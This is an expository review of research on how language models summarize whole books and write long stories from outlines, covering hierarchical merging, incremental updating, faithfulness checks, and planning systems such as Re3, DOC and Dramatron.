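Even the summary of *Dear Edward* that raters gave a 6 for coherence omits about half of the novel's structure. The book alternates between the passengers on a doomed flight and the life of the boy who survives it, but the model's summary covers only the boy. In it, he receives a letter from "Mark" about millions of dollars in a will. Readers of the summary cannot know that Mark was a passenger, and in the human version the money comes through Mark's brother. The score is understandable because raters had to judge coherence without regard to the book, so a summary could score well by leaving out the storyline that would have been difficult to connect.

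Slightly more context would have prevented some errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a request for a dance was mistaken for a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes the meaning clear. The instructions allowed summaries to mark an uncertain reading with a note like "[maybe]".

Raters reported that the model was poor at judging characters' states of mind and at condensing a long chain of events into one. Their complaint would fit summaries that lose a feeling, such as love or resentment, that builds up through small details. But Wu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and a weak model could have the same trouble with a short story that it reads whole.

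Six of the 40 books were non-fiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. This may be because a chapter of history or memoir often makes sense by itself, while a chapter of a novel depends more on what came before. The evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because it comes from only six books.

### Asking a question at every step

A small test in the appendix gives a better idea of what the summaries lost. Wu and colleagues ran the tree again, but at every step they also gave the model a question from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. The model had to answer from the text in front of it or, if it found no answer, summarize whatever was relevant.

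The researchers examined 100 of the resulting final texts themselves:

| Final text | Gave the correct answer | Partly correct, or allowed the reader to infer the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary summary | 10 | 12 |
| Tree run with the question | 29 | 8 |

The gap between 29 and 10 is about 3.5 standard errors if one treats the two sets as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both runs divided the books into pieces, but only the second specified what each step should look for. Much of the lost detail was therefore available to some step, which dropped it because nothing marked it as important. For details of this kind, summarizing without a purpose causes more of the loss than dividing the book does.

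An untuned GPT-3 answered NarrativeQA questions surprisingly well with no summary at all, apparently from memory. A model given the question has more opportunity to use such memories, so reading may not account for all 29 correct answers. A substantial share of the questions also seemed to belong to a different book from the one supplied, so neither method could fairly be expected to reach 100. Most of the questions concern particular facts, so correct answers do not show that a tree could capture a slow change in a marriage.

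The larger NarrativeQA test points the same way. There, a separate question-answering model worked from the finished summaries. It scored 21.0 on a version of ROUGE when it received the texts that go into the final merge, and 18.5 when it received only the final summary. The last merge alone had removed useful detail. A 2020 system by Izacard and Grave, which searched the original text for relevant passages, scored 32.0 with a far smaller model. (OpenAI corrected its first announcement of the NarrativeQA results after learning of earlier work with better ones.)

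Including a question at every step can help preserve the details needed to answer it, but each new question requires another pass through the whole tree, which takes more than 200 calls for an average book. An ordinary summary takes only one pass, and readers can then use it to answer any number of questions, as long as the relevant details survived.

### What the experiment left open

Wu and colleagues thought more reinforcement learning on the final step could in theory make the summaries more coherent, but they had found it difficult to train at the upper levels of the tree. They asked whether longer training episodes that covered more of the tree would help, and whether a model could be trained to divide up hard tasks itself.

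In *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, a member of the project wrote that the method was a simple baseline that would produce worse summaries than training one model on the entire task. The commenter thought a better scheme would let later steps ask questions of earlier ones. If a character in chapter 2 is missing from the summary of chapter 1, the later step should be able to ask "what is this character's deal?" and get an answer from a model that has read chapter 1. Looking back, the commenter thought the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of dividing the work, though some problems still would not divide cleanly.

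The same person defended the experiment on the grounds that the human judgment it needs does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. Training on the opening passages worked, which supports this claim, at least for summaries of modest quality.

The experiment did not compare the recursive summaries with those of a model that reads the whole book. Wu and colleagues judged that training such a model would probably have been infeasible with the simple methods available, partly because the texts were so long. The ratings therefore can't show how much of the incoherence came from dividing the books and how much from the weakness of GPT-3. The prediction that training on the entire task would do better also remained untested.

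## Does it matter whether a book is merged from parts, read in order or read whole?

By 2023, commercial models followed instructions well enough to summarize a book in pieces without special training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two common procedures. The 2021 experiment had no comparison with the same model reading the whole text, but later work added one.

### Merging and updating

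*Hierarchical merging* is the tree from the 2021 experiment without the training. *Incremental updating* has no tree. The model reads the chunks in order and keeps a single summary of everything so far, which it revises after each chunk. Each procedure needs three prompts:

| Procedure | Prompt | What the step sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | Summarize a chunk | That chunk |
| Merging | Merge summaries | Several consecutive summaries |
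| Merging | Merge summaries with context | Several consecutive summaries, plus earlier merged summaries from the same level |
| Updating | Summarize the first chunk | The first chunk |
| Updating | Update the summary | The next chunk and the current summary |
| Updating | Compress the summary | The current summary, once it is too long |

Each merge takes in as many consecutive summaries as the window can hold, with room left for the answer.

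At the bottom of this tree, the model summarizes chapter 20 of the novel about Anna with no information about who Anna is. (Wu and colleagues supplied earlier summaries at this level too.) In updating, the model always has a summary of the story so far, but it rewrites that summary many times. The books in the study averaged 190,000 tokens, or 47 chunks of 4,096 tokens. Once in the summary, a detail from the first chunk therefore has to survive 46 updates, while a detail from the last chunk has to survive none. If each update kept a given detail 98% of the time, 39% of the details from the first chunk would reach the end.

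In practice, the models kept adding to the summary and rarely cut anything, so Chang and colleagues needed the separate compression prompt. Merging didn't need one, since the program regenerated any merged summary that was too long.

Both procedures remain in use. LangChain, a popular software library, offers them under the names "map-reduce" and "refine". *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of summaries that focus on one aspect of a story, used both for books too long for a model's context window.

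### What confused the readers of 100 pairs of summaries

Chang and colleagues collected 100 books published within the previous year and found no summaries of them online, so GPT-4 was unlikely to be repeating one from memory. GPT-4 summarized each book twice, once by merging summaries of its parts and once by updating a single summary as it read the parts in order. Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries without the books, marked each passage that confused them, and wrote a question about it. They marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones.

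The researchers sorted the errors into eight types and gave the rate of each per 100 sentences:

| Error type | What confuses the reader | Updating | Merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity omission | A person, place or thing appears without explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
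| Discontinuity | The time or perspective jumps | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements about the story conflict | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is faulty or unclear | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Summed across the columns, the error rates are about 22 per 100 sentences for updating and 13 for merging, a ratio of 1.7. The raw counts exaggerate the difference, with a ratio of 2.4, because the updated summaries had more sentences (about 3,800 versus 2,800, estimated by dividing the counts by the rates).

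Merging did better on every type except inconsistency, the type closest to the global inconsistencies that no single step can detect. By the same arithmetic, the two rates represent about 29 errors for merging and 37 for updating. Merging lost its usual advantage on this type, but chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the figures don't show that merging causes more contradictions.

This is plausibly because the model sees the old summary and the new chunk together in an update, so it can fit one to the other. A merge combines summaries written in separate steps, and if they disagree, the model can't go back to the book to see which is right. For much the same reason, Chang and colleagues had expected updating to handle connections between chunks better. The evidence is thin, though. The two procedures were also close on language errors, which have nothing to do with distant chapters.

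Contradictions were rare. The three kinds of omission made up 57% of the errors in merged summaries and 65% in updated ones. In a typical example, "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a movement called Arrivalism, and the proofreader asks who the man is.

The same four people later compared 100 pairs of summaries. They preferred the updated version for its detail in 83 pairs and the merged version in 11. They preferred the merged version for its structure by 59 to 35 and for its logic by 53 to 38. Overall they preferred it by 54 to 44, a small enough difference to be chance. Some readers evidently valued the added detail enough to accept a more confusing summary.

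### A coherence score that leaves out the book

The marking cost $3,000, so Chang and colleagues automated it. GPT-4 receives the whole summary S, one of its n sentences, definitions of the eight error types, and two other summaries with 42 worked annotations. It either names an error in the sentence or answers that there is no confusion. The score is the share of sentences without an error:

BooookScore(S) = (1 / n) × Σ [no confusion in sᵢ]

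The bracket equals 1 if GPT-4 finds no error in sentence sᵢ and 0 if it finds any. A 30-sentence summary with errors in three sentences scores 90%, whether the errors are clumsy phrases or contradictions about which character died.

To validate the score, the proofreaders reviewed marks on books they had not annotated. They agreed with 79.7% of the human marks and 78.2% of GPT-4's. The average scores were also similar, at 89.4% for merging and 82.1% for updating with human marks, and 90.8% and 82.4% with GPT-4's. GPT-4 was therefore a fair substitute for a proofreader, although the proofreaders disagreed with about one mark in five from either source. Nobody measured how many errors both had missed.

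With a cheap score available, the researchers could vary the model and the size of the chunks:

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Merging | Updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

Claude 2 was tested at two chunk sizes, which split an average book into either 93 small chunks or three large ones. With large chunks, updating scored 12 points higher and matched merging, so its lower score with small chunks seems to have come mostly from the number of rewrites, not from reading in order.

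Larger chunks did not improve the score for merging, even though they let Claude 2 read almost half of an average book at once. However, GPT-4 computes the score without seeing the book, so the score can't measure most of what a wider view might improve, and the result doesn't show that a wider view is no help.

Summaries of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, illustrate the problem. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of the character Hari, while GPT-4 gave his parentage correctly at one point and incorrectly at another. A reader without the book can notice GPT-4's contradiction but not Claude 2's error, because nothing else in Claude 2's summary conflicts with it. Claude 2's summary therefore scores better on this point, even though GPT-4's was right once. With 88,000-token chunks, Claude 2 also left out the entire story of the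 family's first generation, an omission that need not make a summary less coherent.

### Checking summaries with people who had read the books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) returned to checking summaries against the books themselves. The 14 people recruited to do this had already read one or more of 26 recent novels for pleasure. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims, and the readers checked each claim.

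Of the 205 unfaithful claims that the researchers analysed, 50.2% required indirect reasoning to refute, while 36.8% were refuted by a direct statement in the book. One summary, for example, described a narrative as non-linear, with flashbacks and alternate worlds. The reader rejected this because the narrative was largely linear, which no single passage would establish. Another reader said that, for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

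An attempt to automate the checking supports that remark. The researchers gave models one claim at a time, with different kinds of evidence. Claude 3 Opus did best with the entire book, and less well with passages retrieved by a search program or quotations picked out by human readers. Even with the whole book, it scored only 58 out of 100 at identifying unfaithful claims on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The test covered only 69 unfaithful claims from seven books, and the model dates from early 2024.

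The readers also found that all five models often left out key events, details and themes. Even the two strongest, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, gave too much space to the end of the book at the expense of the beginning. In 2021, Wu and colleagues' raters had noticed the opposite bias, toward the beginning.

Part of the new bias may come from how the books were split. GPT-4 Turbo read them in chunks of 100,000 tokens, and the novels averaged 121,000. If the program filled the first chunk before starting the second, the second held only the last sixth of an average book. A merge that gave both summaries equal space would then devote half of the result to that sixth. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus read chunks of 180,000 tokens, which could hold most of the novels whole.

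The results for faithfulness look like a test of chunk size:

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% |

The scores can't show whether chunk size matters, because each model used only one chunk size. Claude 3 Opus may have done best because it usually saw the whole novel, or because it was a better model and would have scored about 90% with small chunks too. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo may have tied because larger chunks make no difference, or because larger chunks helped a model that was otherwise less faithful. The figure for Claude 3 Opus also covers only 24 of the 26 books, because discrepancies between its summaries of parts of the other two kept it from merging them. Those two were presumably among the longest novels,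 as shorter ones needed no merge.

### The same model with and without division

A fair comparison uses the same model throughout, as Chang and colleagues did in a small test on science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words. GPT-4 summarized each story whole, with the end cut off if the story exceeded its window, and also by updating a running summary after each chunk of 256 or 512 tokens. Summaries from whole stories scored 14.9 for word overlap with human summaries, against 13.7 with the larger chunks and 13.2 with the smaller. In the one story the researchers examined closely, the updated summary covered similar events but was more disjointed. Chunks this small would handicap any procedure, so the result mainly confirms that there is no reason to divide a text this short.

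Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, got a different result with longer texts. They tested their own pipeline on 50 film scripts, which averaged about 40,000 tokens and so fitted easily into the context window of their model, Mistral Large. The model first rewrites dialogue as prose, eight scenes at a time, and then summarizes each group of scenes. A program joins the summaries, and the model compresses the result in pieces until it is near the desired length.

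The pipeline scored 65.7 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to a reference summary, and a single reading scored 54.8. Length accounts for some of the difference, since the model wrote much less than requested when it read a script in one go. But a substantial gap remains at similar lengths. When asked for 1,500 words after a single reading, the model wrote 592 and scored 57.8, while the pipeline wrote 670 and scored 63.6.

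Readers noticed a cost that BERTScore missed. Three experts on Korean television drama rated summaries of three series on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Method | Average length (words) | Key events | Factual accuracy | Readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reading | 219 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.17 |
| Pipeline | 609 | 4.17 | 4.00 | 2.17 |
| Pipeline, then a rewrite | 234 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

The pipeline compresses its pieces separately and then joins them, which may explain why the result read so badly. In the last version, an extra step rewrote the finished summary in a more fluent style. This restored most of the readability and kept the score for key events, and the summary was about as long as the one from a single reading. Three series are too few to settle anything, but the results suggest that reading in parts helped the model collect the events, and that it still needed to work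 on the summary as a whole to make it read well.

### Merging with passages from the book

The closest test for novels is in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025). They used 194 books published after 2022 and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model summarized the books both in one reading and by merging summaries of 8,000-token chunks.

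The researchers also tried a version of what Wu and colleagues had wanted in 2021, merging with the original text at hand. Alongside each summary, their system selects a similar amount of text from the book, and the next merge receives both. They compared three ways to select it:

- A separate program picks out the most important sentences.
- A search program uses the summary as a query and finds the passages that match it best.
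- The model cites numbered passages as it writes its summary, and the system keeps those it cites most.

In another version, the selected text replaces the summaries altogether, so the model merges only extracts from the book.

The main measure, PRISMA, compares a summary with one that an expert wrote. A model splits both into single facts. P is the share of facts in the generated summary that the expert's summary supports, and R is the share of the expert's facts that the generated summary supports:

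PRISMA = 2PR / (P + R)

A summary needs both accuracy and coverage to score well. These are the results for the larger model on books, with text chosen by the sentence-picking program:

| Method | PRISMA | Word overlap with the expert's summary (ROUGE) | Agreement with the book (AlignScore) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reading | 35.2 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Merging | 42.2 | 21.8 | 57.8 |
| Merging summaries and extracts | 45.6 | 22.9 | 58.5 |
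| Merging extracts only | 23.5 | 17.2 | 59.7 |

Merging scored 7 points higher than a single reading on PRISMA, and adding extracts from the book raised the score by another 3. The order was the same for the smaller model, which scored 33.2 with a single reading, 37.8 with merging and 39.2 with merging and extracts. AlignScore, which is computed from the book itself, differed little between the methods. Merging therefore seems to have helped more with choosing what matters than with avoiding mistakes.

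The comparison is somewhat unfair to reading a book whole. The models' context window held 128,000 tokens and the books averaged 133,000, so the researchers cut off whatever did not fit. An average book lost its last pages and a long one lost much more, while the expert summaries presumably covered the endings. It is not clear how much of the 7 points this explains.

Extracts alone did badly because they contained too much casual conversation and scene description. When Ou and Lapata quadrupled the length of the merging input for the smaller model, using only passages from the search program, the PRISMA score rose from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 for summaries and passages together.

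This method also gives the model less access to the book than it may seem to. After the first level, the system selects only from passages that it kept at the level below. If it leaves out the stopped clock in chapter 4 at the first level, no later merge can recover it. The extracts can still correct a summary that has distorted an event. A manual check of one romance novel is consistent with this. With extracts, 73% of the claims in the summary were correct, against 59% for ordinary merging and 60% for one reading. These percentages would fit summaries of about 22 claims, so the lead over ordinary merging may be only three claims.

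### When dividing should help

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to think about these results. They compare the score of a divided system with the best possible score and write the ratio as a product of three factors:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_merge × ρ_model

The factor ρ_task is the share of the best score that remains possible if every chunk yields perfect notes of the permitted kind and the merge is also perfect. Failures in merging lower ρ_merge, and mistakes in the notes lower ρ_model. If the three factors are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, the system reaches 77% of the best score. Dividing the document is then worthwhile if the same model would reach 70% by reading it all at once, but not if it would reach 85%.

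Better models can raise ρ_merge and ρ_model but not ρ_task, which depends only on what the notes may contain. Reading the book whole avoids this limit, but the model may get worse as the input grows. Xu and colleagues prove that if this loss grows faster than linearly with length, and the loss per chunk stays bounded, dividing the book gives better results beyond some length. The result depends on how fast the loss grows. Their measurements support the assumption of faster-than-linear growth for models from 2024, whose accuracy at finding a stored value fell rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens.

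They then tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Dividing the input helped with summaries, questions about texts, and finding a given number in a long list. It hurt when the model had to infer the name of a masked character from dialogue, because the clues were spread across the whole script. The summary results suggest that a model can find much of the content that raises word-overlap scores by reading one chapter at a time. They don't show that dividing preserves the connections in a plot, because word overlap was the only measure used for summaries.

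The number task shows how much the notes matter. If a model is looking for the second-smallest number in a long list and notes the two smallest numbers in each chunk, the right answer must be among them, so dividing the list doesn't limit accuracy. If it notes only the second-smallest number in each chunk, the answer is often lost, and accuracy has a low limit. No one knows an equally reliable rule for what to note from each chapter when summarizing a novel.

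### Letting the model choose the division

A model might do better if it could choose what to look for as it reads. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, make this possible by keeping the text outside the context window. At first, the main model sees little more than the task, the length of the text and its first few words. It writes Python code to inspect passages, cut the text into pieces, and call a model on each piece. The code stores the results in variables, which it can sort, compare or pass to further calls. The main model sees a little of the output and writes more code, repeating this until it has an answer.

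For the novel with three conflicting ages, the main model could have every chapter searched for statements about who is older, then compare them all. If the plot of chapter 38 depended on a stopped clock, the model could go back and search chapter 4 for it. The two fixed procedures, merging and updating, don't allow this because they never return to a chunk after processing it.

The researchers compared GPT-5 alone with a recursive version in which GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the pieces. In one test, OOLONG, a model must classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. In another, OOLONG-Pairs, it must list all pairs of entries that meet some condition.

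| Method | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarizing | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The result for pairs is the most relevant to coherence, which also depends on comparing many distant parts. GPT-5 almost completely failed when it read the whole input at once, even though the input filled only about an eighth of its context window. Repeated summarizing, which resembles incremental updating, also failed, although a much smaller model wrote the summaries. The recursive version could divide the work into as many comparisons as the task required.

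A model that is free to choose how to divide a task can choose badly. On a set of long reasoning problems, the recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Hints about how to divide the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0. With Qwen3-Coder, which made more coding errors, a second level of recursion cut the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other openly available models, also reports redundant calls, badly formatted output and long delays.

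None of these tests involved a novel or a summary. A question about a list of labelled entries has a definite answer and specifies what the model should look for, while a request to summarize a novel gives no such guidance.

### Where the comparison stands

For summaries of whole novels, Ou and Lapata's same-model comparisons favour merging over a single reading, and merging with passages from the book over merging alone. They tested two models from 2024 whose context window was slightly too small for an average novel. The leading models of late 2026 can take in several novels at once, so a single reading no longer has to cut off the ending. They may also lose less accuracy over long inputs, and both changes would help single readings more than merging. The length above which dividing a book helps has therefore probably increased, and for the best current models it could exceed the length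 of an ordinary novel.

The evidence on coherence is weaker than the evidence on content. The same-model comparisons on long narratives mostly measured overlap with reference summaries, which rewards including the right events. Summaries read better when the model read everything at once in the two cases where this was assessed directly, the television dramas and the single science fiction story. Chang and colleagues measured coherence on full-length books, but even their largest chunks held less than half of an average book.

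## How does a system write a long text from an outline?

In hierarchical generation, a system starts with a plan that is much shorter than the finished text, so it can include the relevant parts of the plan in the prompt for every later step. Passages written in separate steps can then follow the same story, even if the prompt for each one doesn't include the others.

### From premise to passage

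An invented novel of ten chapters might grow like this:

| Level | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Premise | After her father's death, Anna returns to the island where she grew up and learns why her brother Ben left. |
| Setting | A small island that only a ferry can reach |
| Outline | 1. Anna comes home for the funeral and finds her father's letters. 2. She learns that Ben took the blame for a fire their father started. 3. She looks for Ben on the mainland and brings him home. |
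| Sub-outline of point 3 | Chapter 8: Anna traces Ben to a boatyard. Chapter 9: She shows him the letters, he sends her away, and she misses the last ferry. Chapter 10: Ben joins her on the morning boat. |
| Passage from chapter 9 | "The ferry was already past the harbour wall. Anna put down her bag and watched its lights shrink toward the island." |

Here the prompt for every chapter includes the setting, so the step that writes chapter 9 has the detail about the ferry even if the chapter that first mentions it is not in the prompt. A step that worked from only the last few pages could easily have Anna walk home instead of taking the ferry.

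An outline might specify only that Anna finds some letters in chapter 3 and shows them to Ben in chapter 9. The step that writes chapter 3 has to fill in what she does after finding them, and it might have her burn them so that her mother will never read them. The step that writes chapter 9 then follows the outline and has her show Ben the letters. The two chapters contradict each other, even though both follow the outline.

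### The first two-stage writers

In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) used only a one-sentence premise as the plan for each story. They trained their models on about 300,000 stories that people had posted on Reddit in reply to short prompts. One model wrote a prompt, and a second wrote a story from it. Five judges compared each of 400 pairs of stories, one written in these two stages and the other by a model without a prompt, and preferred the two-stage story 67% of the time. The stories were only 150 words long, though. The story-writing model was also about twice the size of the paper's plain language models, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

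Standard models in that experiment learned to ignore the prompt, because it is easier to learn which words tend to follow each other than how a premise shapes a whole story. Fan and colleagues responded by training a second model on top of the first, to learn what the first had missed. The problem persisted in later models, and it limits how much a good plan can help, because the text may not follow it.

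*Plan-and-Write* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) uses a storyline to turn a title into a story. It compares a static method, which plans the entire storyline before any writing, with a dynamic one, which alternates between planning and writing. The static method produced more coherent stories, although the stories were only about five sentences long.

### Re3: a plan in every prompt

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, extended the method to stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. Their system used versions of GPT-3 and had four stages:

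- **Plan.** The model expands a premise into a one-sentence setting, up to three characters and an outline of three points.
- **Draft.** For each point, the model writes four passages of 256 tokens.
- **Rewrite.** Despite the name, this stage chooses among several drafts of each passage. Two small trained models score the drafts for coherence with the preceding text and relevance to the current outline point.
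- **Edit.** The system collects facts about each character and corrects a new passage if it conflicts with them.

Each drafting call is limited to 1,024 tokens, about a third of the length of the finished story, and this limit includes the passage being written. The prompt contains the most relevant notes on the setting and characters, the outline points for earlier sections, a summary of a few recent passages, the current outline point, and the full previous passage. Its information about the early part of the story therefore comes mainly from what the plan said would happen. In Anna's novel, the prompt for chapter 9 would include the fact that she finds the letters, but probably not that she burns them.

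The researchers generated stories from 100 premises, and three crowd workers judged each pair. The main rival was GPT-3 with the premise and as much of the preceding text as would fit in the same window. Three further comparisons removed one stage at a time:

| Re3 compared with | Coherent plot (Re3 v. rival) | Relevant to premise (Re3 v. rival) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 with recent text only | 60.0% v. 45.7% | 64.0% v. 44.0% |
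| Re3 without the plan | 63.3% v. 46.7% | 63.7% v. 50.7% |
| Re3 without the choice of drafts | 56.0% v. 42.3% | 63.3% v. 42.7% |
| Re3 without editing | 57.3% v. 60.3% | 59.3% v. 59.3% |

(Raters could approve both stories or neither, so the figures in a pair need not add up to 100%.)

Removing the plan lowered coherence by 17 points, but it also removed the summaries and other context from the drafting prompt, so the drop can't be attributed to the outline alone. Choosing the best of several drafts helped almost as much. Editing made no measurable difference, and Yang and colleagues still found facts that changed over time and outline points that never appeared in the story. The editing stage looked only for conflicts about characters, and it detected even those poorly.

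In the outline for one of the published stories, Shannon travels to the 19th century, meets Jaxon and falls in love with him. The story's opening leaves out the journey and has Jaxon propose to Shannon's friend Hannah. Later passages return to the planned romance because the outline is in every prompt. The researchers describe this as the system correcting itself, but the proposal to Hannah remains in the text.

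### DOC: a longer outline and a way to enforce it

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022), much the same team that built Re3, saw that its three-point outline left the model too much to improvise and that the text often strayed from the outline. In *DOC*, they addressed both problems.

DOC's outliner splits each main point into smaller events, usually two or three, and then splits those again. It assigns a setting and characters to each event. It also tries to infer a new fact about a character each time that character appears in the outline, so the prompt for a later passage can describe how the character has changed.

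The outliner also works from limited context. When it adds an event, its input includes the events above that event in the tree and the immediate subdivisions of each. A call that plans chapter 9 of Anna's novel would include the three main points and the plans for neighbouring chapters under point 3, but not the plan for chapter 3. A filter removes events that repeat something elsewhere in the outline, and another model checks that an event is in a sensible place relative to nearby ones. Neither checks for contradictions between distant branches, so a plan can contain global inconsistencies for the same reason that prose can.

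The second new part, the *controller*, works while the model writes. After each token, a small model estimates how well the passage so far matches its outline item. The system adds this estimate to the main model's own score for each possible next token, w:

score(w) = log P(w | prompt and passage so far) + λ × log P(match | passage so far and w)

Suppose the main model gives "train" a probability of 0.20 and "ferry" 0.10, while the controller estimates the chance of matching the outline item as 0.2 with "train" and 0.6 with "ferry". If λ is 0, "train" is twice as likely. If λ is 1, the products are 0.04 and 0.06, so "ferry" is more likely. DOC starts each outline item with λ at 0 and raises it with every further call until the text has covered the item. If λ is too high, the prose becomes narrow and repetitive.

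An early version of the controller kept approving passages that started on topic and then drifted away from it. To teach it to detect this drift, the researchers trained it on passages whose first half matched the summary and whose second half came from elsewhere in the same story.

Yang and colleagues compared DOC with Re3 by generating 20 stories of about 3,500 words with each system. Both systems used the same main outline and the same model, OPT-175B, for the prose. Three people judged each pair of passages. They rated 67.6% of DOC's passages as coherent, against 45.1% of Re3's, and 65.3% as relevant to the outline, against 37.1%.

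The gain in coherence is large, but the raters compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words, each covering one main outline point, rather than whole stories, so they could have missed a conflict between a story's beginning and end. The researchers report that long-range factual consistency remained a problem, with occasional glaring errors such as a character's name or gender changing. In a smaller test on ten stories, removing either the detailed outline or the controller clearly reduced relevance. Coherence also fell, by about 12 and 8 points, but those differences could have been due to chance.

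Even with the controller, only 58.5% of the events at the lowest level of the outline took place in the right passage or one next to it, compared with 37.8% without it. This reduces how much an outline should help a mystery with a clue like the stopped clock. If each planned event has a 58.5% chance of appearing, independently of the others, the clue and its explanation both appear only 34% of the time. Models have become much better at following instructions since 2022, so these figures are no guide to current systems.

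### Dramatron: a plan that a writer can change

Dramatron, a system from DeepMind, writes scripts for stage and screen (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2022, *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*). It starts from a *log line*, a summary of the central conflict in a sentence or so. The model then writes a title, a list of characters, a list of scenes, a description of each location and finally the dialogue. The list of scenes gives each scene's location, its place in the dramatic arc and a short account of what happens.

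The whole list of scenes fits in the model's window of 2,048 tokens, so one call can plan an ending that resolves something from the opening, even though the full script may run to tens of thousands of words. The model has much less of the story to work from when it writes dialogue. The prompt contains the log line, the scene's summary and location, descriptions of the characters in it, and information about the previous scene. The paper does not list earlier dialogue among the inputs. If Anna tells her mother in scene 3 that the letters are ashes, the prompt for scene 9 does not include that line.

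Mirowski and colleagues use "coherence" to mean that the levels form a unified whole, without assuming that the text is logically or emotionally consistent. They designed Dramatron for use with a human writer, who can edit any level, ask for alternatives, or go back and change the plan. A writer who liked the burning of the letters could go back and rewrite scene 9 to fit, but Dramatron would not make that change by itself. Fifteen theatre and film professionals tried the system in two-hour sessions.

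People also edited DOC's plans in 20 trials, spending up to 15 minutes on revisions before the system wrote the story. They judged DOC's passages closer to their intentions in 80% of responses and Re3's in 17%. Because all the editing came first, no one could adjust the plan to fit what the prose added.

### The two weaknesses of a fixed outline

The first weakness of a fixed outline is that it cannot include facts added during writing, such as Anna burning the letters. A more detailed outline leaves fewer facts to invent, but an outline that settled every fact would be as long as the book. *STORYTELLER* (2025) still uses a fixed plan. Its writing step keeps strictly to the planned events and also receives the text of the preceding chapter, partly to keep the style consistent. With that design, the system would have the text about the burned letters when writing chapter 4, but not when writing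 chapter 9.

The second weakness is that an error in the outline carries over into everything developed from it. Suppose the outline has Ben leave the island in spring because of a fire that happens in summer. One chapter shows him leaving and another shows the fire. Each matches its part of the outline, so comparing the chapters with the outline would not reveal the error, and a controller like DOC's would push the text toward it. Yang and colleagues saw such errors spread from outline to draft. Errors higher in the outline affect more text, and an error in one of three main points could affect a third of the book.

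### Revising the outline during writing

A system could deal with the first weakness by updating the plan after each chapter. Once Anna has burned the letters, the plan for chapter 9 might change so that she has to convince Ben without proof. (That might even be a better scene.)

*Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024) presents DOME, a system that plans in more detail as the story develops. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, cites DOME's reported conflict rate as 15% to 27% lower than those of Re3 and DOC. But DOME also keeps a memory of the story, so the lower rate may not come from the changing outline alone.

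TreeWriter (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for human authors. It keeps a document as a tree in which each parent holds an outline of its children, and both the author and an AI assistant can edit any level at any time. The design is based partly on research showing that people often return to their goals and plans as they write. In a study of 12 people, TreeWriter did better than Google Docs with Google's Gemini assistant on idea development, the AI's helpfulness and the author's sense of control. These benefits to the writer don't establish that the documents had fewer contradictions.

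A plan that changes too easily stops being useful as a guide. If Re3 had rewritten its outline to fit the opening chapter, Shannon's story might have become a romance between Jaxon and Hannah. Because the outline stayed fixed, the story returned to its premise. A sensible compromise would be to protect the ending and main turning points while letting smaller events change, but someone still has to decide which events are turning points and which are smaller, and some, such as burning the letters, could count as either.

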